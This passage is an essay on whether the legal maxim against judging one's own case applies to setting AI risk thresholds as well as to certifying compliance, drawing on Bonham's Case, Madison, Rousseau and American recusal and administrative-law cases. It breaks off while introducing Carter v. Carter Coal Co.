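# Does the rule against judging one's own case apply to setting AI risk thresholds as well as to judging compliance?

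## The maxim, the two kinds of decision and the stages of an AI regime

*Nemo iudex in causa sua*, "no one is judge in their own case", is a legal maxim that bars people from deciding disputes in which they have a stake. Lawyers apply it mainly to judges, but an international agreement on dangerous artificial intelligence would raise the question of how much further it extends. Suppose a group of states agrees to prohibit AI models above a certain level of danger, and one of those states is home to the companies with the most capable models. Its delegates help write the limit, and its own testing institute then reports that all of those companies' models fall below it. Anyone who accepts the maxim will object to the testing, because the state is judging its own side. It is harder to say whether the same objection applies to writing the limit. The delegates weren't deciding anyone's case when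 they negotiated it, but a slightly more generous limit may have benefited their country more than any lenient test report. The leading AI powers, chiefly the United States and China, could end up both setting the limits and judging compliance in any regime they joined.

### Origin and grounds of the maxim

The classical text of the maxim is a law in the Code of Justinian, the sixth-century collection of Roman imperial enactments. The emperors Valens, Gratian and Valentinian addressed it to the urban prefect Gracchus in the late 370s. They decreed that nobody may "act as judge in his own case, or interpret the law for himself" (*The Enactments of Justinian*, trans. Scott, 1932), because it would be very unjust to let anyone decide their own affair. The emperors were themselves making law when they wrote this, but they did not mention lawmaking.

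English lawyers reached the same rule from their idea of a lawsuit. The earliest writers on English law held that a case needs three persons: a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge. Yale (1974), in *Iudex in propria causa*, traces the maxim to the understanding that the three must stay distinct. Orth (2023), in *The Right to an Impartial Judge and "Involuntary Recusal"*, retells an example from the fifteenth-century jurist Sir Thomas Littleton. By one manor's custom, the lord could seize cattle that strayed onto his land and keep them until the owner paid whatever damages the lord set. A lord who had lost a halfpenny's worth of grass could demand a hundred pounds. Littleton thought such a custom against reason, and the common law did not enforce unreasonable customs.

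Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, finds two grounds for the maxim in a passage of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). The first is accuracy. Hobbes wrote that people act for their own benefit, so a party to a dispute is unfit to arbitrate it and will probably get it wrong. The second is fairness between the parties. Even a party who was perfectly fit to judge would hold an advantage the other side lacked, and equity gives both sides equal benefit, so if one may judge, the other may too.

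The accuracy ground carries over easily from courts to rule-making bodies, because a stake in the outcome can bias someone who writes a general rule just as it can bias a judge. The fairness ground carries over less easily, because it supposes a dispute between two sides, one of which has made itself the judge. A committee choosing a threshold for all future AI models may have no such dispute before it, although states that expect the threshold to hold back their own industry might well disagree.

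The common law also allowed an exception for necessity. If someone sued every judge of the Court of Common Pleas in a kind of case that only that court could hear, the judges would have to decide it themselves, because nobody else could. An AI regime would face the same difficulty if every state able to test the most capable models also had a stake in the result.

### Dr Bonham's Case

In the leading precedent, the same body licensed doctors, tried them and punished them. A charter from Henry VIII, confirmed by Parliament, gave the College of Physicians the sole right to license doctors in London and for seven miles around. Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge doctor of medicine, began to practise in the city in 1606 without a licence. The College's censors examined him, found him unfit, fined him a hundred shillings and told him to stop. He carried on and told them he would practise in London "asking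 no leave of the College". They imprisoned him for seven days, and he sued them for false imprisonment.

Bonham won in 1610. Sir Edward Coke, chief justice of the Common Pleas, wrote the report of the judgment, *Dr. Bonham's Case*. According to Coke, the College's power to fine and imprison covered doctors who treated patients badly, but not those who merely lacked its licence. He gave five reasons for reading the charter that way. The fourth, which is the one lawyers remember, was that the censors could not be "Judges, Ministers, and parties" at once. They were judges when they gave sentence, ministers when they issued the summons, and parties because half of the forfeiture went to the College. Coke also wrote that the common law will treat an Act of Parliament as void when it is "against Common right and reason". Historians still argue over how much he meant by that. By the eighteenth century,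 as Orth recounts, Sir William Blackstone had rejected the idea, holding that no English court could stop Parliament if it plainly enacted that a man should try his own causes.

Two features of the case bear on AI. First, the College's charter also let it make ordinances, but Coke aimed his fourth reason at the sentencing. Second, the censors' stake was less personal than the famous phrase suggests. Vermeule points out that the money presumably went to the College's treasury rather than to the censors, and that the College earned nothing by sending Bonham to prison. The censors shared the College's interest in its income and monopoly. The staff of a national AI testing institute would be in much the same position, since they would own no shares in the companies they test but would work under a government that wants those companies to win. If the maxim covers Bonham's censors, it seems to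 cover the institute's staff too.

### Rule-setting and adjudication

Rule-setting means making a general standard for future cases. Adjudication means applying a standard to a particular party based on facts about that party. Lawyers call rule-setting "quasi-legislative" when a body other than a legislature does it, and adjudication "quasi-adjudicative" when a body other than a court does it. The two terms come largely from American administrative law, where one agency often does both. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), in *Administrative Procedure Act*, describes rule-setting as legislative because it concerns the future, applies generally and depends on policy, while adjudication settles past and present rights and liabilities. Licensing counts as adjudication under this scheme.

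People who work with the distinction between making rules and deciding disputes don't think it is sharp. In *Rulemaking "Due Process"*, Gellhorn and Robinson (1981) observe that courts make law too, but they do so in the course of settling disputes, whereas a rule-setter deliberately makes general law apart from any one controversy. They add that some rules are hard to distinguish from the decision of a particular dispute. For example, a rule might set a limit on AI models that only one company's next model would exceed.

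The two kinds of decision can be told apart by the facts each one needs. In 1942 the American scholar Kenneth Culp Davis coined the terms "adjudicative facts" and "legislative facts", and the drafters of the US *Rules of Evidence* based one of their provisions on them. The Advisory Committee's notes to the rules, following Davis, define adjudicative facts as facts about the parties to the case: what they did, when, how and why. Legislative facts concern the world at large and help a decider to work out what the law should be. The notes give the example of *Hawkins v. United States* (1958), in which the US Supreme Court kept the rule that one spouse could not testify against the other. The Court reasoned that such testimony would be likely to destroy almost any marriage, which is a claim about marriages in general and clearly open to dispute.

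Davis argued that a party should be able to answer adjudicative facts with rebuttal evidence, cross-examination and argument, because it knows its own conduct better than anyone. He did not want to hold legislative facts to the same standard of proof, because the facts that matter most for hard policy questions are seldom beyond dispute. An AI regulator deals with a legislative fact when it asks whether models that can guide a novice through making a pathogen would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic, and with an adjudicative fact when it asks whether a particular company's model gave such guidance in a test last month.

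### Interest and prejudgment

A decider can fail to be impartial through interest or prejudgment. An interest is the decider's own stake in the outcome, such as money, power or a competitor's loss. Prejudgment is making up one's mind beforehand, with or without a stake. The maxim in its classical form concerns only interest. The usual remedy for either is recusal, which means standing aside from the decision.

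A land dispute in Winnipeg shows the difference. A city councillor had promoted a high-rise development and urged the finance committee to make city land available for it, then took part in a committee's decision on the rezoning. A residents' association challenged the decision in court, but in *Old St. Boniface Residents Association Inc. v. Winnipeg (City)* (1990), the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada let it stand. A councillor with a personal interest, beyond the interest all citizens share, must not take part if a reasonably well-informed person would conclude that the interest might influence the vote. This councillor had no such interest. He had prejudged the matter to some degree, but the majority thought that some prejudgment comes with a councillor's job. Prejudgment would have disqualified him only if his mind had been so fixed that arguing with him was futile.

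In an AI regime, a settled opinion and an interest in the outcome will often occur together, though they need not. A scientist who has written for years that a certain class of models is too dangerous to build has a settled opinion but perhaps nothing to gain. A government whose companies earn their revenue from those models has an interest, even if its officials have never thought about the danger and approach it with open minds. The maxim supports an objection to the government but not to the scientist. Objecting to people with settled opinions would also disqualify many of those who know the subject.

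### Thresholds and the stages of a regime

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the limits that an AI regime would set by what each one measures. A risk threshold states the probability and severity of harm that is still acceptable. An invented example is a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills a thousand people. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. Some writers use the term "red line" where no safeguard would make the ability acceptable. A compute threshold is a number of operations used to train a model. Regulators can measure it easily, but it is an imperfect proxy for danger. Evaluation tests whether a particular model crosses a threshold. Certification is the formal finding that a model, a developer or a state complies with the rules.

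Put in order, the work of an international regime would run roughly as follows.

1. The member states, or a body they create, choose a risk threshold.
2. Specialists translate it into capability or compute thresholds that someone can check.
3. Specialists also write the test methods, including what result counts as crossing a threshold.
4. Evaluators test a particular model.
5. A certifying body decides, on the results, whether the model, developer or state complies.
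6. Some organ of the regime settles disputes and decides what follows from a breach.
7. The members revise the thresholds as models and knowledge change.

Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024. The experts generally agreed that neither companies alone nor governments alone should set thresholds, and they named conflicts of interest as a problem. But the question covered "setting and evaluating thresholds" together, so it is unclear whether they feared bias in setting the thresholds, in testing against them, or both.

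### What it would mean for the maxim to govern rule-setting

The claim that the maxim governs rule-setting can mean three things, and a person may accept one of them while rejecting the others.

The maxim can mean that rule-makers with a stake in a rule must recuse themselves. Vermeule notes that the US Supreme Court has cited Thomas Jefferson's manual of parliamentary practice for the principle that legislators should not vote on questions in which they have a personal interest. Applied to AI, this would bar the American and Chinese delegates from voting on a risk threshold. This is the most demanding reading, and it would leave the choice to states with less at stake and, in many cases, less knowledge of the models.

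The claim can also be about the content of rules, whoever writes them. In *Calder v. Bull* (1798), an early US Supreme Court case, Justice Samuel Chase wrote that no legislature could rightfully enact certain kinds of law, including one that let someone judge their own cause. His colleague James Iredell answered that ideas of natural justice have no fixed standard and that only the Constitution could supply one. On Chase's principle, the leading AI powers could vote on every threshold, but they could not write a clause that let each state certify its own models. Someone who thinks the maxim binds only judges can accept this limit on rule-making, because it protects the way compliance is judged.

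Or the claim can be advice that people who design institutions should avoid giving rule-making power to interested parties where a better choice exists. This would be a reason, for example, to give the leading AI powers a minority of seats on a committee that sets thresholds, though other considerations could outweigh it. It would not void any vote or exclude any delegate.

There are four competing views of how far the maxim reaches. The narrowest holds that it binds only judges, and that other controls must keep rule-makers honest. A broader view holds that it binds rule-makers too, as James Madison argued when he compared legislation to judging the rights of large bodies of citizens. A third view holds that it applies to both kinds of decision, but more strictly to a finding about one party than to a general policy. Vermeule doubts that it is a rule at all, and treats impartiality as one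 of many goods that designers must weigh against each other, including expertise and independence.

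## The view that the maxim binds judges only

The narrowest view is that people with a stake in a rule may help make it, and that the maxim only stops them from deciding cases under it. American and English courts have mostly taken this view of lawmaking. The arguments for it are strong, but each depends on conditions that an international AI regime might not meet.

### Laws that bind their makers

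Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that people can safely legislate for themselves if the law applies to all of them. In book II, chapter 4, he says that the general will, meaning the citizens' shared will for the common good, is always right because each voter takes the word "each" to mean himself, and thinks of himself as he votes for all. A citizen who votes for a harsh tax will have to pay it, so the same self-interest that would corrupt him as a judge in his own case makes him careful as a legislator.

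This protection disappears once the citizens decide about a particular person or thing. Rousseau wrote that they are then judging something foreign to them and have no principle of fairness to guide them. The matter becomes a dispute between the individuals concerned and the public, and he could see no judge fit to decide it. He thought the people of Athens were acting as magistrates rather than as lawmakers when they appointed leaders, or voted honours for one man and penalties for another.

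Two chapters later, Rousseau builds the same condition into his definition of law. A law, he says, is what the whole people decrees for the whole people. It may create privileges, but it may not name who will receive them. He adds that we need not ask whether such a law is unjust, because nobody is unjust to himself.

Immanuel Kant reached a similar result in section 46 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797). He argued that someone who makes decisions for another person can always wrong that person, but nobody can wrong himself by what he decides about himself. This relies on the Roman law maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, which means that no wrong is done to someone who consents. He concluded that only the united will of all may legislate, with each deciding the same thing for all and all for each. Kant did not extend this freedom to trials, and wrote in section 49 that the sovereign may not judge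 and can only appoint judges.

An AI treaty could fit this pattern. Suppose the United States and China agree to set a capability threshold at which each must halt its own developers. A looser threshold would let American companies continue for longer, but it would also expose the United States to more dangerous Chinese models. China would face the same tradeoff, so each country would have an interest on both sides of the question.

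The argument covers fewer cases than it first seems to. Rousseau allowed a law to create classes of citizens and set the qualifications for joining them, so drafters can write qualifications that only they will meet, without naming anyone. Kant, in the same section 46, denied the vote to servants, apprentices and all women, who had to obey laws made by others. By his own reasoning, those laws could wrong them. The argument also fails where the makers of a rule do not bear its burden, and it hardly applies to appointed regulators, who seldom belong to the industry they regulate.

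### Representatives with interests

A judge should have no connection to the parties, but voters want a representative who is connected to them and will look after their interests. Almost any general law also gives legislators a stake. If everyone with an interest in a tax bill were excluded, nobody would be left to vote on it. Excluding only the members with the largest interests would leave districts without a say on the industries they depend on, such as mining or farming.

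Legislatures do have a narrow rule about personal interests. Judge George MacKinnon described it in a dissent in *Association of National Advertisers v. Federal Trade Commission*, a December 1979 D.C. Circuit case about disqualifying a regulator. The US House of Representatives told its members to vote on every question unless they had a "direct personal or pecuniary interest" in it. In practice, each member judged for himself whether he had such an interest. By the weight of precedent, the House could not take away a member's vote unless he was voting on his own case. That exception fits the judges-only view, because a chamber that votes on one member's case is acting as a court.

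Delegates to a treaty conference are in much the same position as elected representatives. Their governments send them to defend national interests, and a conference that excluded everyone with such an interest could not commit the states whose models matter most.

Legislators are supposed to represent interests. This is a reason to include interested parties in setting rules, but it does not entitle those parties to set the rules alone. A legislature made up only of mine owners could not defend its mining law on that ground. A threshold committee drawn only from the leading AI powers would have the same problem, because a dangerous model could hurt people everywhere.

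### Hearings for a few, politics for the many

Two tax cases from Denver show how American courts distinguish people who are entitled to a hearing from those who must rely on politics. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of the adjoining land, according to how much each lot had benefited. The owners objected in writing, but the city council approved the charges without giving them a hearing. The US Supreme Court held that this denied the owners due process. Before a charge became final, each owner had a right to argue against it, however briefly, and to offer evidence if need be.

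In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a landowner complained that it had received no hearing before Colorado's tax authorities ordered a 40 per cent increase in the valuation of all taxable property in Denver. This time the Court ruled for the authorities. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, giving everyone a direct voice is impracticable. He wrote that their rights are protected "in the only way that they can be in a complex society", through their power, "immediate or remote", over the people who make the rule. He distinguished *Londoner* because it concerned a small number of people whom the city had singled out on individual grounds.

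English law came to a similar position in *Bates v Lord Hailsham* (1972). A committee under the Lord Chancellor planned to abolish the fixed scales of fees that solicitors charged for property transfers. By statute it had to consult the Law Society, the solicitors' main professional body. Bates belonged to a smaller association and asked the High Court to stop the order until the committee had consulted that association too. Mr Justice Megarry refused. He accepted that the rules of natural justice govern quasi-judicial decisions and that officials owe a general duty of fairness in administrative ones. But he did not think that either applied to making legislation, whether by Parliament or by a committee using powers Parliament had delegated. He noted that delegated legislation often affects people substantially without anyone consulting them, and that they have no remedy.

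All three decisions concern the right to a hearing. Lawyers treat that right and the maxim as two separate parts of natural justice, and a court can drop one while keeping the other. One can consistently think that a council need not hear every landowner before it raises all their valuations, and that a councillor who owns half the street should not vote on the increase. In *Bates*, the president of the Law Society sat on the committee that was setting solicitors' pay, but Bates's complaint was about consultation.

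Holmes's reasoning might still apply to the maxim. If voters can remove a self-serving legislator, they may not need a judge to do it for them. But this depends on voters having the power he described. MacKinnon listed Americans' protections against a biased member of Congress: elections (every two years in the House), the dilution of any one member's bias among 535 members, the need for both houses to agree, and the president's veto. A small appointed committee setting AI thresholds would have none of these protections unless its founders supplied substitutes.

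### Consent to treaties

States have a more direct protection than Holmes's taxpayers had, because they can refuse to sign a treaty. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. A state that thinks a risk threshold favours its rivals can stay out, and one that signs has, in Kant's terms, consented to the rule. Some international lawyers, Valentin Jeutner among them, go further and argue that the maxim has no place in political disputes.

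The need for consent also makes recusal rather pointless in treaty negotiations. If the American delegates stood aside while others chose a threshold, the United States would lose its vote at the conference, but it could still reject a threshold it disliked by refusing to ratify the treaty.

Consent gives weaker support to limits that change after a treaty enters into force. Many treaties let a committee or a majority of members make such changes to technical limits. A state that ratified such a treaty accepted the procedure, but it may never have accepted the new limit, and the members who voted for the change may have gained from it. States may also consent under pressure. The Vienna Convention voids a treaty that one state obtains through the unlawful threat or use of force, but a government might sign an AI treaty only because its economy depends on American or Chinese models and it needs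 to keep access to them.

The signatories' consent also does not justify a lenient threshold to anyone outside the treaty. Such a threshold could permit a model that helps someone start an epidemic, which could then spread to a country that never signed. That country would have good reason to complain that the signatories set the limit to suit themselves.

### The children's advertising case

The case in which MacKinnon dissented is the best-known American test of how impartial a rule-maker has to be. Michael Pertschuk became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in 1977, and soon began campaigning against television advertising aimed at young children. He spoke of its "moral myopia" and accused advertisers of exploiting children's trust. In November he sent a newspaper columnist a speech and wrote that he had tried in it to lay the legal foundations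 for "a fundamental assault on television advertising directed toward young children".

In April 1978 the Commission proposed a rule that would have banned television advertisements aimed at children too young to understand what an advertisement is for. For older children, it would have banned advertisements for the sugared foods worst for their teeth and required advertisers of other sugared foods to pay for health messages. Four trade associations asked Pertschuk to recuse himself. He declined, the other commissioners supported him, and the associations went to court. The cereal maker Kellogg later joined them.

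In *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978), the trial judge, Gerhard Gesell, disqualified the FTC's chairman. Gesell took his test from a 1970 case about the Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, which the FTC had accused of falsely advertising that their courses qualified students to become airline stewardesses. While that case was before the Commission, an earlier chairman gave a speech that mocked the idea of "becoming an airline's hostess by attending a charm school". The appeals court set aside the FTC's order against the schools because a disinterested observer might conclude that the chairman had judged the facts before hearing them.

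The Cinderella case was an adjudication, and Pertschuk was making a rule. Gesell applied the test anyway because Congress had given FTC rulemaking some features of a trial. Opponents of a rule could cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts, and the FTC had to support the rule with substantial evidence. He called this a "hybrid proceeding" and held that Pertschuk had conclusively prejudged facts the proceeding was meant to settle.

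The political scientist Jeremy Rabkin, in *Rulemaking, Bias, and the Dues of Due Process at the FTC* (1979), attacked the ruling while the appeal was pending. He accepted that Pertschuk was a convinced partisan, but argued that a regulator who writes general rules does political work, such as deciding which problems matter and how much cost the public will bear. Commissioners make speeches to test opinion, to persuade companies to change without a rule, and to build support in Congress. If courts made them talk like judges, Rabkin thought, they would still make political choices but hide them better, and Congress could more easily avoid calling them to account. He added that an accountable commission cannot be more impartial than the politicians it answers to.

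Rabkin admitted that the line between making rules and judging cases is blurred. The FTC could have charged Kellogg alone with unfair advertising, and a decision against Kellogg might have set the policy for the whole industry. But he found an agency's prejudice more worrying when it was directed at one company. A general rule affects more interests and so provokes more political opposition, which he suspected was one reason agencies often preferred to bring single cases. That opposition depends on the people burdened by the rule being able to organise.

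The D.C. Circuit reversed Gesell by two votes to one, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 1980. Judge Edward Tamm, who had also written the Cinderella opinion, held for the majority that rulemaking remains rulemaking even when Congress adds some trial procedures. The facts that Pertschuk was accused of prejudging, such as whether small children understand advertising, were legislative facts and did not concern any particular advertiser's conduct. If Congress had passed the ban itself, nobody could have objected that its members had made up their minds. Congress had delegated the task to the FTC only because there were too many unfair practices for legislators to define. The statute even required the Commission to publish its reasons for a proposed rule before hearing comments, which it could hardly do without forming a tentative view.

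Tamm held commissioners to a stricter standard than members of Congress, whom no court can disqualify for bias. The law required the FTC to listen to comments, and comments would be useless if a commissioner could not change his mind. Tamm therefore allowed disqualification where challengers showed, by clear and convincing evidence, that the commissioner had "an unalterably closed mind on matters critical to the disposition of the proceeding". Pertschuk was not disqualified because, in the majority's view, he had argued for a legal theory and could still abandon it.

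MacKinnon thought this test protected biased officials behind "a fence that is horse high, pig tight and bull strong". He would have disqualified a commissioner whose substantial bias on a critical fact probably prevented him from taking part fairly, and he thought Pertschuk should have been disqualified even under the majority's test. The administrative lawyer Schwartz (1995), in *Bias in Webster and Bias in Administrative Law*, agreed that the test is virtually impossible for a challenger to meet. He wrote that if Pertschuk's mind was not closed, it is hard to think of anyone's that would be. On that reading, the majority gave rule-makers nearly the same freedom as legislators, even though rule-makers are not elected.

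Schwartz also discussed a 1994 case in which the Supreme Court of Oklahoma let a state commissioner help set Southwestern Bell's telephone rates, although he had secretly been an informant in an FBI investigation of the company's employees. The court reasoned that rate-setting is legislative, so the commissioner did not have to be neutral. Schwartz called the decision a blunder, because setting one company's prices affects it much as a judgment would. An AI limit that only one developer's model comes near would affect that developer in the same way.

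The advertisers won through politics. In *Stoning the National Nanny*, Pertschuk (1981) recalled that they went to Congress with a reported 16 million dollars to spend against the proceeding, and that representatives of 32 companies and associations worked together to oppose it. *The Washington Post* had already ridiculed the proposal as the work of a "national nanny". Pertschuk admitted that he had treated the FTC as if it were independent, when "the Congress held the whip". In 1980 Congress barred the Commission from basing the rule on the unfairness of such advertising, and in 1981 the Commission dropped the proceeding.

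The advertisers' success is a very clear example of what Holmes described, people using their power over those who make the rules. They lost their claim to an impartial rule-maker and still stopped the rule. But Pertschuk's account shows how much this protection depends on organisation and money. The small children the rule was meant to protect could not vote, and parents and health groups had far less to spend on their behalf.

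### A closed mind and a stake in the outcome

Pertschuk was accused of prejudgment, not of standing to gain from the ban, so the ruling does not show that people may write rules that would benefit them. Tamm's reasons do not carry over to personal interest either. A regulator has to form opinions about the industry and talk about them to do the job, but does not have to own shares in the companies that a rule would help. A commissioner with money at stake may also keep an open mind, listen carefully to every comment, and still lean towards his own profit.

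The same gap appears in the precedents behind the ruling. Tamm relied on *Hortonville Joint School District No. 1 v. Hortonville Education Association* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let a school board dismiss striking teachers after negotiating with them. He noted in a footnote that one of the Court's reasons was that the board had no financial or personal stake in the decision.

Another of his footnotes cites a case closer to that of a government that favours its own AI industry. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975), opponents of nuclear power objected that the Atomic Energy Commission, which had approved the construction of nuclear plants, was biased towards promoting atomic energy. The court rejected the objection, holding that officials had to weigh the arguments in good faith but did not have to be impartial in their own minds. An institutional preference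 for an industry was therefore not enough to disqualify them. A state that hosts the leading AI companies may share such a preference, but it also expects tax revenue and military strength from their success. The court did not decide whether expected gains of that kind would disqualify officials.

Schwartz compares two Supreme Court cases about optometrists that better support allowing interested parties to make rules. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), Alabama's optometry board, which excluded employed optometrists, brought disciplinary charges against optometrists who worked for a corporation. The Court disqualified the board's members because they competed with the people they were judging. In *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), the Court upheld a Texas law that reserved two-thirds of the seats on a similar board for members of an organisation of optometrists in private practice, since the challenge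 did not arise from a disciplinary case. Schwartz concludes that a board is not invalid merely because the regulated profession dominates it, but that people can object to its members' interests when it proceeds against them.

That is close to the judges-only view, though it shows only what the US Constitution permits. An older case in Schwartz's article, *Spring Valley Water Works v. Schottler* (1884), weighs against that view. A company that supplied water to San Francisco objected to letting the city's own board set the company's rates. Schwartz reads both the majority and the dissent as assuming that an impartial body must set such rates, but the company lost and the board kept its power.

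Defenders of the narrow view can reply that an unbiased judge can still protect people from a biased rule. Gellhorn and Robinson point out that American agency rules do not enforce themselves. People can ask a court to review a rule before it takes effect, and the agency cannot punish anyone for breaking the rule without first giving them a hearing before an impartial tribunal.

A compliance hearing protects the accused less than it seems to. Tamm's opinion quotes the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and Richard Merrill, who write that when the FTC enforces a valid rule, the accused company may dispute whether it broke the rule but may not reopen the facts on which the Commission based it. Similarly, a developer accused of crossing a compute threshold could prove to a fair tribunal that its training run stayed below the limit, but it could not argue there that a rival's government had chosen the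 limit to suit the rival. Only a court or another body with power to review the threshold itself could hear that complaint, and an international regime would have such a body only if its members agreed to create one.

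## The view that the maxim binds rule-makers too

The best-known argument that the maxim covers legislators is in James Madison's *The Federalist 10*, published in the New York *Daily Advertiser* on 22 November 1787. Madison was urging New Yorkers to accept the proposed US Constitution and wanted to show that it would control factions. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, large or small, whose shared passion or interest turns them against other people's rights or the lasting good of the community.

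### Madison's argument

Madison wrote that no individual may judge his own cause, because his interest would certainly bias his judgment and might well corrupt his integrity. He then claimed that a body of men is just as unfit to be both judge and party, or even more so. His reason, given later in the essay, was that moral and religious motives do little to stop individuals from acting unjustly and grow weaker as more people act together.

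Madison argued in Federalist No. 10 that many of the most important laws are "judicial determinations" about the rights of large bodies of citizens instead of single persons. The legislators come from the classes whose rights they are settling, which makes them "advocates and parties to the causes which they determine". If both claims are right, a legislature often judges its own cause.

He gave three examples. A bill about private debts is a question between creditors and debtors. Justice ought to decide it, but both groups sit in the legislature, and the more numerous one will probably win. Landowners and manufacturers would disagree about whether to restrict foreign manufactures, and probably neither would think only of justice and the public good. Dividing up taxes seems to need "the most exact impartiality", yet hardly any other law tempts a majority so much to be unfair, because the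 majority saves every extra shilling it makes the minority pay.

A risk threshold for AI works somewhat like the tax. A looser limit saves money for the developers that a stricter one would have held back, and most of them are in a few countries. The added danger of an epidemic or a failed power grid falls on people everywhere. The countries that host the developers bear some of that danger, which gives them a reason for restraint, but they keep most of the savings.

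The fairness ground for the maxim assumes a dispute between two sides, and Madison's examples show that laws can involve one too. A law on debts plainly has two sides. So does a tax law that costs one class far more than another, even if it binds everyone and names nobody, as Rousseau required. But Madison was careful to speak of "many" important acts, not all, and some laws don't divide people in this way. Almost everyone gains from a ban on murder, for example.

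Vermeule calls Madison's use of the maxim doubly, and perhaps triply, metaphorical, because the vote is legislative, the legislators' interests are indirect, and the "cause" may belong to a whole faction rather than to any one member. This is a fair objection to calling legislators judges, but a weaker one to the worry about bias, because a creditor who votes for strict enforcement of debts gains whether or not the vote counts as judging. Still, the indirectness matters, since a small share in a class's gain should tempt a person less than a bribe would. Madison relied on his claim that people feel less restraint in groups, which he supported only by appealing to general experience.

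### A cure that needs many factions

Madison accepted that creditors would vote on laws about debt. He wrote that the parties "are and must be themselves the judges", because the main business of a modern legislature is to regulate conflicting interests. A country could get rid of factions only by abolishing liberty, which he thought worse than faction, or by giving all its citizens the same opinions and interests, which he thought impossible. He wouldn't rely on wise leaders either, because "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". He proposed to control the effects of faction instead.

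A minority faction can be voted down, but a majority faction is harder to control, and Madison's answer to it was a large republic. A large society has more interests than a small one, so a majority with a common motive to oppress others is less likely to form. If one does form, its members will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. He added that people with a dishonest plan trust each other less as the number who must agree to it grows. He also thought elected representatives might take a wider view than their voters, though he admitted that they might cheat the voters instead.

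An AI regime with two dominant members would be much closer to Madison's small society. The United States and China are rivals, so each has a reason to block a threshold that favours the other. But they may share an interest against everyone else. Both could gain, for example, from safeguards so expensive that no third country's developers could afford to catch up, or from a level of risk that seems acceptable only to the countries that collect the profits. Such a deal would need only two governments to agree, so the distrust that Madison expected among many conspirators would do little to prevent it.

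The obvious way to apply Madison's remedy is to bring in more states and give their votes real weight. This would work fairly well against a rule that the United States and China wanted to impose on others, because the other members could outvote them. It would work less well against a lenient limit on the two powers themselves. Madison conceded that a minority faction "may clog the administration" even when it cannot pass laws. A state that wants no strict limit on its developers only has to block one, and either power can do that if the regime cannot bind it without its consent.

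### Legislators who must withdraw

In his manual of parliamentary practice for the US Senate, published in 1801, Thomas Jefferson wrote that a member must withdraw when a bill concerns the member's private interests, and that the chamber may disallow the member's vote even after counting it. He based this rule on the maxim, which he called a "fundamental principle of the social compact". The U.S. House of Representatives still prints the manual alongside its own rules, in *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

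The House has not followed him very strictly. Members with a private interest don't usually withdraw even from debate. The Senate once threw out a senator's vote on his own right to his seat, but the House has never done the same. Its recorded rulings also define a disqualifying interest narrowly, as one that affects a member directly and "not as one of a class". When a single question affected the seats of several members, each abstained on his own case and then voted on his colleagues' identical ones.

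Some states have firmer written rules. Alabama's constitution, for example, forbids legislators to vote on any bill in which they have a personal or private interest, according to NCSL's survey of state law, *Conflict of Interest-Related Recusal Provisions*. But the Center for Public Integrity's *What should a lawmaker with personal stakes in a bill do* (2004) reports that the vast majority of states see no problem if a bill affects a legislator in the same way as a wide group of people.

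Courts may also leave enforcement to the legislators. When Vermont legalised civil unions, opponents challenged the law because some representatives had joined a betting pool on the vote. According to a memorandum from the Vermont Legislature, the state's Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Dean* (2001) that only the chamber could decide whether a member's interest was disqualifying. This left the chamber to judge its own members, which is in tension with the rule against judging one's own case.

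The US Supreme Court considered a recusal law in 2011. Michael Carrigan, a city councillor in Sparks, Nevada, had voted to approve a hotel and casino proposed by a company that employed his campaign manager, Carlos Vasquez, as a consultant. Carson Now's *U.S. Supreme Court Reverses Nevada High Court, Upholds Nevada's Ethics Law* recounts that Carrigan had disclosed this, but the state's ethics commission censured him for voting at all. Nevada's highest court ruled for Carrigan, holding that an elected official's vote is protected speech.

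The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Nevada Commission on Ethics v. Carrigan* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that legislators have no personal right to their votes because they cast them as trustees for their constituents. He also noted that both houses of Congress had adopted recusal rules within 15 years of the founding. When the case returned to Nevada in 2013, the state court held that Carrigan should have abstained. City Ethics reports that the judges relied partly on an exchange that took place while the legislature was considering the law. A state senator had asked about campaign managers, and the governor's lawyer replied that a legislator should probably abstain if the same person had run one campaign after another.

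*Carrigan* gives the broader view limited support. The Court held only that a state may require legislators to recuse themselves, and Carrigan was voting on one company's project, which is close to adjudication. A Nevada legislator voting on a statewide gambling law would have raised Madison's problem more directly.

### Statutes that let people judge themselves

Justice Chase remarked in *Calder v. Bull* that no legislature could rightfully make someone judge of their own cause, but this remark did not decide the case. Connecticut's legislature had ordered a new hearing in a dispute over a will, and the Court let the order stand.

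Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) accepted that Parliament was supreme, but let judges read a statute narrowly to keep a man from judging his own case. He imagined an Act that gave a man power to try all cases arising in his manor. If the man became a party to one of them, judges should assume that Parliament had not foreseen this and read the Act as not covering it. They would have to let him try his own case only if the Act expressly said so. If judges could reject even express words, they would stand above the legislature, which Blackstone thought would subvert all government.

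Anyone interpreting an AI treaty would probably be in the position of Blackstone's judges. If the treaty said only that "national institutes shall certify models", an arbitrator could reasonably hold that a state's institute may not certify models built by the state itself. If the treaty expressly allowed a state's institute to do so, the arbitrator would have to accept it, though Chase's principle would still give governments a reason not to sign.

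### Competitors who regulate competitors

American courts have been much stricter when one business writes rules for its rivals. The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), about a federal law meant to end disputes over pay and hours in coal mining. The law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with more than half of the miners, set maximum hours for the whole industry. Similar majorities could set minimum wages in each district.

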